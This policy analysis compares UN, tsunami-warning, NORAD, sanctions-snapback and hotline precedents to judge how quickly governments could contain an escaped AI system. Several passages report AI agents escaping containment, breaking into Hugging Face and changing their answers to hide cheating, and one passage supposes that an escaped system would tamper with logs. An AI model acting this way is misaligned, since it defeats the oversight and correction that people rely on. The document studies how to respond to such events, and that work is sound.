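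The UN has no troops of its own. The Charter's drafters expected members to provide forces to the Security Council through special agreements under Article 43, but no state has ever concluded one. This slowed the UN's response to the Rwandan genocide in 1994. The killing began on 7 April. The Council first voted to shrink its peacekeeping force there, and voted to enlarge it to 5,500 only on 17 May. According to the UN's independent inquiry, 550 troops were in place by 25 July. By then the genocide was over and some 800,000 people were dead.

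In Libya, by contrast, French aircraft struck two days after the Council authorised force on 17 March 2011, because France, the United Kingdom and the United States had planned for military action and had aircraft within range. In Korea, President Truman announced American air and naval support hours before the Council recommended that states help South Korea. Execution was fast in both cases because a few states had already largely prepared it or even begun it. The Council helped by giving them legal cover and making it easier for other states to join.

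In an AI emergency, Article 41 of the UN Charter already lets the Security Council order the "complete or partial interruption" of communications, including post, telegraph and radio. Such a resolution would bind governments, which would then have to instruct their companies under their own laws. A government with no law allowing this would have to find another way to compel its companies.

WHO's declarations have a milder form of the same weakness, because the recommendations that come with them are not binding. On 30 January 2020, WHO declared COVID-19 an international public health emergency, its highest level of alarm. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19 in 2021, called February 2020 a lost month because most governments waited to see what would happen.

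### What the list leaves out

The table lists well-known crises, not a random sample, and its biases run in both directions. Cases in which a body never decided have no elapsed time, so any average would exclude them and understate the delay. The Ukraine row records a failure, but many other conflicts never came to a vote, often because diplomats knew that a veto was coming.

However, a body that took a long time to decide may have been able to move faster. The Council spent some of its 119 days on Kuwait waiting to see whether sanctions and diplomacy would work while the coalition assembled its forces. With a two-day deadline, it might have done something else. None of these bodies has faced a threat that it knew would become irreversible within hours, so the record is weak evidence of how they would behave under that pressure.

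The times also depend on the starting point chosen. The 2014 Ebola declaration took about eight months, rather than four and a half, if measured from the first known infection in December 2013. The list covers only bodies that had to make a new decision, so it excludes arrangements such as tsunami warnings and the "snapback" of UN sanctions.

With these limits, the record supports only the narrow claim that the Security Council can produce a text within a day if the facts are clear, no permanent member objects and the text asks others to act. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate odds. But an AI loss of control would resemble the slow cases more than the fast ones, because the facts would probably be unclear at first, the company involved would probably be from the United States or China, which both hold vetoes, and the response would require physical measures.

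### The Security Council's meetings on AI

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, convened by the United Kingdom, and its second in December 2024, convened by the United States. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that tracks the Council's work, also lists informal sessions hosted by individual members, including one on disinformation and hate speech.

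South Korea held a larger debate on 24 September 2025. The United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It* records that Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of AI-enabled cyberattacks that can disrupt critical infrastructure in minutes, and that Yoshua Bengio listed the loss of human control among the risks. The members had heard about both the danger and its speed the year before the events of summer 2026. In December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement, which Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes. Four of the Council's fifteen members can issue such a statement at any time, and it does not commit the others.

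The UN Security Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. France, which held the Council's rotating presidency, scheduled the session for the week when world leaders gather in New York, so the two-month gap reflects the diplomatic calendar more than how fast the Council can meet. Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told members that agents from leading companies had escaped containment and changed their answers to hide cheating. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke.

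Several of the requests would directly affect the response chain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for international mechanisms to report serious safety incidents and for common standards for testing models (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Liberia's ambassador argued that the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising a defence, and that technology affecting war and sovereignty falls within its remit (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). The meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development (Polish broadcaster RMF24, *Bez porozumienia ws. AI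 na szczycie ONZ*).

Latvia convened the next meeting, an open debate on 24 November 2026. Its theme was conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change, and WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) lists early warning, mediation and peacekeeping among the planned topics. These topics are much further from loss of control than the September agenda was. Guterres highlighted three risks: AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and powers. He asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and shared methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak reported that he also wanted direct communication channels between countries to prevent miscalculation. Neither outlet reported a decision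 by the Council.

In September 2025 Guterres asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In November 2026 he was still asking governments to start negotiating it. This gives a rough idea of the pace. Weapons treaties are harder to produce than incident reports, and the Council doesn't negotiate them, but many of the same governments would have to agree on any powers for an AI emergency.

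### The American objection

The United States has consistently opposed global governance of AI in public. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in India that countries should reject attempts at global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports. The next day Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share good practice and help countries build their own expertise.

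This position rejects international control but leaves some room for cooperation in an emergency. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had said the administration was highly sceptical of supranational bodies but open to working more closely with other countries on certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Washington and Beijing were also discussing a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents.

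The American objection matters most before a crisis, when states would have to agree on any powers delegated in advance. The United States might vote quite differently during an actual catastrophe than a speech in September would suggest. But if it changes its mind only after a system has escaped control, the Council would have to improvise, and improvised measures are usually the slow ones in the record above.

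China's position is mixed. Fu supported shared governance and emergency response, but he also insisted that every country should choose its own AI technology and warned against blocs and "digital hegemony". It's hard to tell from this whether China would accept an outside body with any authority over a Chinese data centre.

### Why the Council is poorly equipped

Two weeks before the September meeting, New York University's Center on International Cooperation published *Aware but Unwired*, a study of the Council. It finds that members know about AI's risks but have few ways to act on them, and it identifies five gaps. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI and does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. Responsibility is hard to attribute with existing mechanisms. Members have not worked out when AI creates a threat to peace in the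 Charter's sense, and the Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work.

The study is mainly about AI in armed conflict, so its findings need some adapting to the case of an escaped system. The gaps in expertise and attribution readily apply to that case, and both would delay a Council vote even if no member had a veto. The UN's scientific panel could supply some of the expertise, but the Council has created no systematic way to consult it.

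Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can impose sanctions or authorise force. States could lose days arguing over whether a malfunctioning commercial product qualifies. The Council has found such a threat without an aggressor before. In September 2014 it determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. However, it did so 41 days after WHO's emergency declaration, and it chose weaker wording for COVID-19, so the precedent gives little reassurance about speed.

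The Center on International Cooperation thinks the permanent members are too divided to create a dedicated AI committee under the Security Council. It recommends adapting what exists through regular briefings, expert monitoring and an agreed reading of Article 39. Security Council Report (2026) calls the Council "not yet wired for purpose" and proposes a working group with outside members to coordinate and share information. Neither set of reforms would give anyone the power to shut down a data centre, but regular briefings could save hours on the first day of a crisis because ambassadors would already know what an AI agent is.

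## The historical record: authority delegated in advance and automatic triggers

Governments have delegated authority in advance or set automatic triggers in several international arrangements. The fastest act within minutes, but one took three and a half months and another has never worked. Each also leaves some steps of the response chain to others.

| Arrangement | Who can act | What sets it off | Time taken | What it leaves to others |
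| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacific tsunami warnings | Scientists on duty in Honolulu | A large undersea earthquake | Under 10 minutes (2025) | Alert levels and evacuation |
| NORAD, air defence | A joint US-Canadian command | An unknown object on its sensors | Under a day (2023) | Permission to shoot |
| Space Charter, satellite images | An officer on call | A request from an approved user | About 2 hours to handle a call, often days to a first map | Rescue work |
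| Snapback of sanctions on Iran | Any participant in the 2015 nuclear deal | A complaint of "significant non-performance" | 30 days (2025) | Enforcement |
| World Bank pandemic bonds | An outside firm applying a contract | Deaths, spread, growth and a 12-week wait | About 3.5 months (2020) | Spending the money |
| UN Charter, Article 43 | The Security Council | A call for troops | Never used | Supplying the troops |

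### Minutes: tsunami warnings

Countries around the Pacific run a shared tsunami warning system through UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. Scientists at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu, a US government office, watch for earthquakes around the clock and can send a threat message to every member without asking anyone for permission.

An earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula on 29 July 2025. *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP*, by McCreery, the director of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, reports that the centre sent its first message in under ten minutes. That message put the magnitude at 8.0 and warned only Russia and Japan. A forecast for the north-west Pacific followed after 52 minutes, and one for the whole ocean after an hour and 43 minutes. An 8.8 earthquake releases about 16 times as much energy as an 8.0, so the first message badly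 underestimated the event, but it was still useful because it told the nearest countries to start preparing. McCreery also notes a problem with the forecast that best matched the ocean buoy readings, which assumed the wrong earthquake mechanism.

Scientists can send a rough first estimate because the message commits nobody to anything. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) states at the top that it is for information only and that national authorities will determine the level of alert. Governments have delegated the detection and notification steps of the response chain but kept the decision.

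The international service was too slow to be of much use on the nearest coast. *Tsunami 30.07.2025 Kamchatka*, a timeline of the Russian response, shows that the regional centre declared a warning six minutes after the earthquake, even though it had estimated the magnitude at only 7.0. All its messages had arrived by 23:38 UTC, before instruments registered the first waves at 00:02. The first international forecast came about 15 minutes after those waves.

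Hawaii had far more time. McCreery's *PTWC Response as a US TWC* reports that the centre issued a "watch", the lower level of alert, for Hawaii after about ten minutes. The centre raised it to a warning after 78 minutes, once a deep-ocean buoy had confirmed a major tsunami. Waves were due at Hilo about six and a half hours after the earthquake, so officials there had more than five hours left.

A watch causes little disruption and is easy to cancel. Ten days earlier, after a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in the same region, the centre had issued a watch for Hawaii and cancelled it in under 40 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *Tsunami, Earthquake Warning In Hawaii Called Off*.

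A fast warning also needs someone to receive it. The Honolulu centre detected the Sumatra earthquake of December 2004 within about 15 minutes, but the Indian Ocean had no warning system. The centre's staff had few official contacts to call in the region, where the tsunami killed some 230,000 people.

### NORAD and national permission to shoot

NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, comes much closer to an international body with weapons. The United States and Canada set it up in the late 1950s. Its American commander has a Canadian deputy and answers to both governments. Officers from the two countries watch the same sensors and can launch fighters from either side of the border.

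In February 2023 an unknown object drifted from Alaska into Canada. NORAD detected it late on the evening of 10 February, according to the Pentagon account in Yukon News' *Prime Minister Trudeau orders take down of unidentified object over the Yukon*. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Joe Biden spoke the following afternoon. Both authorised shooting it down on their militaries' recommendation, according to the White House's *Readout of President Biden's Call with Prime Minister Trudeau of Canada* (2023). An American F-22 then destroyed the object over Yukon. The Canadian Prime Minister's office published a matching account.

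The joint command could track the object and send aircraft without negotiation, but it needed permission to fire. Permission came quickly because only two leaders had to agree, and their militaries had already given them the same advice.

NORAD didn't need to know whose object it was before shooting it down. Canadian searchers gave up after about a week without finding the wreckage, and Biden said on 16 February that this object and two others shot down that weekend were most likely private or scientific. Because the object had no crew and was flying over an almost empty region, the two governments were prepared to destroy it without identifying it. They would have been much slower to destroy an unidentified program running on a hospital's servers.

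NORAD has also waited too long for permission. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, waited about two days to formally approve a higher alert, although his defence minister had quietly begun preparing Canadian forces. On 11 September 2001, clearance to shoot down hijacked airliners reached NORAD's north-eastern sector at 10:31 a.m., 28 minutes after the last of the four planes had crashed. The American government later allowed certain generals to give such an order themselves if they had no time to reach the president.

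That is pre-delegated authority in the strict sense, but it is national. Canada has also stayed out of American missile defence. The two countries are very close allies, but they share sensors more readily than the authority to fire: NORAD warns of incoming missiles, and a purely American command decides whether to fire interceptors at them.

### Hours: satellites after a disaster

The International Charter: Space and Major Disasters (the Space Charter) is an agreement among 17 space agencies and satellite operators to supply free images after floods, earthquakes and similar disasters. Under its *Charter Activation Process*, an approved user, usually a national disaster agency, calls an operator, available day and night, who checks the caller's identity and the request form. An emergency officer then picks the most suitable satellites and drafts a plan, and the members point their satellites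 accordingly "if it is possible to meet the request".

No committee of governments meets at any point, and the request can come from outside the affected country. Over the Charter's first 25 years, 55% of activations came from users in another country, the UN or an Asian partner network, according to the International Charter's *1,000 activations for the International Charter*. An AI equivalent could use this feature, because the first government to notice an escaped system may not be that of the country where it started.

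The International Charter's *2024 Annual Report* shows that staff handled a call within two hours on average that year. One of the few long delays involved an oil spill off Trinidad and Tobago, where the user had marked out a very large area and nobody could reach them by phone.

The images took longer. Of 85 activations that year, 13 produced pictures of the disaster within six hours and another 15 within a day, about a third in total. Ten received a finished map within a day, and the most common delivery time was within four days. Delegation removed the political delay, but satellites still had to pass overhead and analysts still had to interpret the images.

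These times are also measured from the request, and people can be slow to make one. The Charter's thousandth activation followed an earthquake that struck Afghanistan on 2 November 2025, but the request arrived on 3 November.

In 2024 the Charter responded to only 17 of the 50 deadliest natural disasters, according to the International Charter's *Global Reach*. Members supply satellites on a best-effort basis, and UN-SPIDER's *International Charter Space and Major Disasters* notes that they can refuse a request if they think other efforts suit the disaster better. This freedom is probably why agencies from rival countries are willing to belong. But if states could opt out of an AI containment plan in the same way, a system could survive in the states that did.

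### Weeks: the return of UN sanctions on Iran

The clearest precedent for an automatic trigger at the Security Council is the "snapback" of sanctions on Iran. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015), so Russia and China voted for the trigger they later opposed.

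Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls the mechanism a reverse veto. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. A permanent member, which can normally use its veto to block sanctions, could instead use it to block the resolution needed to keep the old ones from returning.

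France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council did not adopt a resolution to continue sanctions relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so the proposal failed without a veto. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, which was midnight GMT, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). Some accounts therefore give the date as 28 September.

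The trigger took effect on schedule. Thirty days is far too long for an AI emergency, but the drafters chose that period to leave time for diplomacy, and the same rule could have a six-hour deadline.

The clock also started only when a participant decided to complain. Iran had begun reducing its compliance in 2019, but the three European governments did not complain until seven weeks before the resolution was due to expire. "Significant non-performance" is a judgement, so someone still had to make a decision, although any one participant could now make it instead of the fifteen Council members.

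China, Iran and Russia never accepted the result. In their *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025), they called the attempt "legally and procedurally flawed". According to Sedehi, they argued that the Europeans had not completed the deal's own dispute procedure, which had stages of 15, 15, 15 and 5 days, and had lost the right to use the trigger by breaking their own promises to Iran. The resolution's paragraph on snapback mentions only the notice and the 30 days, which favours the Europeans. However, the Europeans had earlier complained that Iran had not exhausted the dispute procedure.

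The United States had tried to trigger snapback earlier, in August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members rejected its right to do so, and the UN restored no sanctions. When only certain states may use a trigger, others can dispute whether a state is entitled to use it, and that dispute could easily use up a short window for action.

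The 2025 trigger changed the UN's official position, and the Secretariat considers the sanctions reapplied, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Enforcing them is harder, because the committee that oversees them works by consensus, so Russia and China can block its decisions and even its agenda. In March 2026 the two countries objected to the Council discussing the sanctions at all, and it had to vote on whether to hold the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. On 17 September they vetoed a new mandate for the panel of experts that would have monitored violations. By then the committee still had no chair and could do no work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

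Governments that want to enforce the sanctions can still rely on them, and the United Kingdom insists that they bind every UN member. Sedehi expects many other states to use the dispute as a reason not to comply. An automatic order to disconnect data centres would probably meet the same response. It could take legal effect within hours, but a government that disliked it could claim the trigger was invalid and leave the machines running.

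### Pandemic bonds and the missing UN army

In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to pay for the response to epidemics in poor countries. Investors earned high interest and would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions in the contract. The bonds were meant to replace weeks of appeals to donors with a payment triggered by published numbers.

The conditions for a coronavirus required deaths above set levels, spread to more than one country, continued growth in cases, and at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak. In mid-April 2020, about 11 weeks after WHO declared an emergency, the outside firm that checked the conditions confirmed that COVID-19 had met them. The bonds and related insurance contracts then released about $196 million for 64 of the poorest countries, and the last transfers took until September. By then, most governments had closed schools and borders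 and begun to reopen them.

The bonds had already failed to pay out during an Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,200 people. Under the contract, a payout required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda recorded only a handful. The World Bank did not issue a second series.

Every condition in the contract was measurable, but the conditions could be met only late in an outbreak. Deaths lag behind infections, and a 12-week wait rules out an early response. Investors wanted strict conditions to protect their money, while the countries at risk would have wanted looser ones. An AI trigger that companies helped to write might have the same fault, with clear thresholds set so high that they would be crossed only after the damage was obvious.

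Article 43 of the UN Charter, under which members were to sign agreements to supply the Security Council with forces, failed at an earlier stage. It called for the agreements to be negotiated "as soon as possible", and Article 45 called for air force units to be ready for urgent action. Military representatives of the five permanent members began work on the details in 1946, but they disagreed about how large the force should be, whether each power should contribute equally, and where the troops should be based. By 1948 they had told the Council that they could not resolve these disagreements.

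The drafters had agreed on the principle but left the numbers for later. A treaty on containing a dangerous AI system could easily end the same way if it promised cooperation but left the list of data centres and the people entitled to disconnect them to a later protocol.

### Two false alarms

Missile warning shows the opposite danger, which is responding too easily. On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

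On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so claiming that he alone prevented a war goes too far. But both alarms came from systems built to detect a measurable physical event, and an automatic launch rule tied to those systems would have fired missiles both times. No missiles were fired because people had a few minutes to consult a second source.

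How much delay to keep depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A needless tsunami watch disrupts part of an evening, so scientists can issue one on a rough estimate. A needless nuclear launch would have killed millions of people. Most responses to an AI emergency would fall between the two, and governments could delegate those that would do little harm if mistaken while keeping a human check on the rest. The check would be harder than in 1979, however, because an escaped AI system might deliberately tamper with the logs that investigators use as their second source.

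### Whether an AI emergency meets the conditions for delegation

The tsunami service relies on a physical signal that its members do not dispute. Seismometers in many countries record the same earthquake within minutes, and no government owns the evidence. An AI emergency leaves some physical traces, such as electricity use and network traffic, but a dangerous system may look much like a busy one, as OpenAI's engineers found with the agent traffic of May 2026. The company also holds the data. A trigger could instead use a cruder event, such as a developer's report that it has lost control of a system, which Gomez and colleagues would treat as grounds for escalation. That signal is clear enough, but it depends on the developer noticing the loss of control and being willing to report it. An AI emergency would therefore only partly meet this condition.

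The response also has to be narrow and easy to undo. Warning other governments meets this standard, as does asking companies to preserve logs or put staff on standby. Pausing a single training run mostly meets it, since engineers can usually resume from a saved copy. Shutting down several countries' data centres does not, because hospitals, banks and power companies use the same machines. Even a short pause may cause commercial losses that are hard to reverse if a competitor keeps working. Snapback's drafters considered sanctions reversible, but a later vote could not simply restore everything Iran lost.

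Conflicts of interest would probably do the most damage to a similar mechanism for AI. No Pacific country gains when its neighbours miss a tsunami warning, and a space agency gives up very little when it photographs a flood. Central banks, which lend each other currency in a panic, mostly want the same outcome. If control of an AI were lost, governments would share an interest in being told, and perhaps in helping a state that asked for help. A compulsory halt would divide them, because it would fall mainly on the United States and China, and each would suspect the other of exaggerating an incident to slow it down. The quarrel over Iran suggests that, given this suspicion, the two would soon abandon a trigger agreed in advance unless both had strong reasons to keep it.

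The two arrangements that work best also get a lot of practice. The Space Charter has handled more than a thousand requests. After the Kamchatka tsunami, the organisers of the Pacific tsunami warning system sent member states a questionnaire within ten days and held an online review on 13 August, according to the International Tsunami Information Center's *PTWS Post-event Brief* (2025). An AI containment trigger might go off only once, so governments would have no earlier case to help them correct its thresholds or find outdated contact details. They could partly make up for this with drills and by using the same contacts and procedures for smaller, more frequent AI incidents.

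## Hotlines and small groups of states as a faster channel

A compulsory halt to dangerous AI activity would fall mainly on the United States and China, which makes a general agreement hard to keep but may also open a faster route. If most frontier AI compute sits in a few countries, their governments could agree by telephone to switch it off and tell everyone else afterwards. They would not need a vote or a new treaty, and they would already have authority over most of the hardware.

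### Where the chips are

The most detailed public estimates of each country's share of AI computing power date from March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues for Epoch AI, lists about 500 of the largest AI machines, with roughly 75% of their combined computing power in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are rough because the list covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total, Chinese operators publish little, and companies have built a great deal since.

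Shares by location also understate how much the two governments control. University of Oxford researchers reported in 2025 that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres worldwide that other organisations use for AI work. An American cloud company can usually shut down its machines in another country from its headquarters. President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he follows through, concentration may rise further.

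The remaining tenth is still plenty of hardware for copies of an escaped system. The world's stock of AI chips more than triples each year, so a tenth of today's stock equals the entire stock of about two years ago. Washington and Beijing could shut down most of the capacity quickly, but they would need help from other host countries within days to shut down the rest. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have a different kind of power because they supply advanced chips, chip-making machines and memory. Cutting off those supplies would slow the construction of new data centres but wouldn't affect those already running.

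### Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet leaders wrote to each other through their embassies. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962, which offered a way out of the crisis, reached the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). Embassy staff had to translate it, encode it and send it in four parts. The last part reached the State Department at about 9 p.m. Washington time, roughly eleven hours after the embassy received the letter. Khrushchev had his next letters read out on Moscow radio, which was quicker.

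The two governments agreed on a direct teletype link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August, ten months after the crisis. They chose text over voice because leaders speaking through interpreters can easily misunderstand each other. Operators at each end sent test messages around the clock.

The hotline had its first serious use in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. American and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving his carriers were going to the ship's aid. Soviet crews watching the carriers would otherwise have had to guess where the planes were going. Two days later, Premier Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson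 moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on what they had to report until 1971, when each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1988 they opened the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices staffed around the clock that exchange notices of missile launches and similar events in fixed formats. Most of the messages are routine, which helps because the staff use the equipment constantly and a message doesn't cause alarm just by arriving. After Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would continue to send launch notices.

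In 2013 the United States and Russia set a precedent for software by agreeing to use the centres for cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration sent a warning through them about interference in the American election. The message arrived promptly, but the two governments have never agreed on who did what.

### Calls that nobody answered

The American record with China is much worse. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, which then made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people on board. A direct telephone link between the two presidents had existed since 1998, but Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador, later said Chinese officials did not answer his calls for about twelve hours.

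In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The two countries' defense chiefs did not speak again until April 2024.

In both cases, the problem was how Beijing handles crisis communication, not the equipment. Chinese officials can rarely speak for their government before the leadership has settled on a position, and Beijing has often treated military contact as dependent on good relations. Waiting for the leadership would slow any conversation about an AI emergency, but it would matter less for a written alert between technical offices, where the person on duty only has to confirm receipt and pass it on. The dependence on good relations is harder to design around, because a serious AI incident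 would probably happen when relations were already bad, or damage them.

Calls do sometimes get through. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not about to attack, after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared it was. But a channel that works only sometimes is a weak basis for a plan with a 48-hour limit.

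### Why central banks moved in days

On 8 October 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the central banks of the United Kingdom, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland jointly announced interest-rate cuts. The Fed's committee had approved its cut in a conference call the day before. China also cut its rate that day but did not join the joint announcement.

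The same institutions acted even faster with swap lines, under which one central bank lends its currency to another in exchange for the other's. The Fed had opened two in December 2007. Three days after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, it added three partners and about $180 billion of capacity, and in October it removed the limits for its largest partners. On Sunday 15 March 2020, as the pandemic caused a rush for dollars, the Fed and the five central banks with permanent lines cut the cost of borrowing through them. Four days later, the Fed opened temporary lines to nine more central banks.

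Central banks could do this because each governor or committee already had the legal power to act without asking a parliament or negotiating a treaty. Each bank carried out its part on its own books. The governors also knew each other well from regular meetings in Basel, and they had all gained from earlier cooperation. They could try to stop the panic without first establishing who had started it.

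However, the joint rate cut came 23 days after Lehman failed, so "days" describes only the last part of the process. The Fed also lends through these lines to friendly countries and has never had one with China. The closest AI equivalent would be an official in Washington and another in Beijing who could each order a shutdown under domestic law and had already discussed when to do it. The legal power would be easier to copy than the trust, which central bankers built over decades of meetings, and the two officials would represent governments that are competing with each other in AI.

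### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China held no official AI dialogue between May 2024 and September 2026, as Xiao notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start one when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it, and they held the first session during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, as Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports. The dialogue carries some weight because both men have direct access to their presidents, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

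American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The formal agreement followed on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit, and late that evening the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says that the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place by November. It also says that they had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", which did not exist yet.

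The Chinese version is almost the same, but it refers to artificial intelligence and "AI-related incidents", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology. China's foreign ministry said it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it. The difference is probably harmless, but a written definition would be useful because an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident could claim that an ordinary AI agent was not "super intelligence".

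CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Bessent said later talks could cover what to do about uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. A protocol for dealing with such agents would go well beyond notification.

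In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping AI under human control, and he confirmed the plan for a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. The channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing or human control.

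Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing had objected. Xi nevertheless called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

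The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. At a press conference the same day, Trump, who had spent the autumn opposing new guardrails, said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

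Their next meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. Reuters expected that tariff cuts and the trade truce would need to be settled there, so AI may not get much time. The summit falls nearly three months after the September agreement, so it would be a reasonable time to announce that the channel is open, with a named office at each end. The first US-Soviet hotline was operating about ten weeks after the agreement to build it was signed, even though engineers had to run cables through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki.

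### What the two governments have left open

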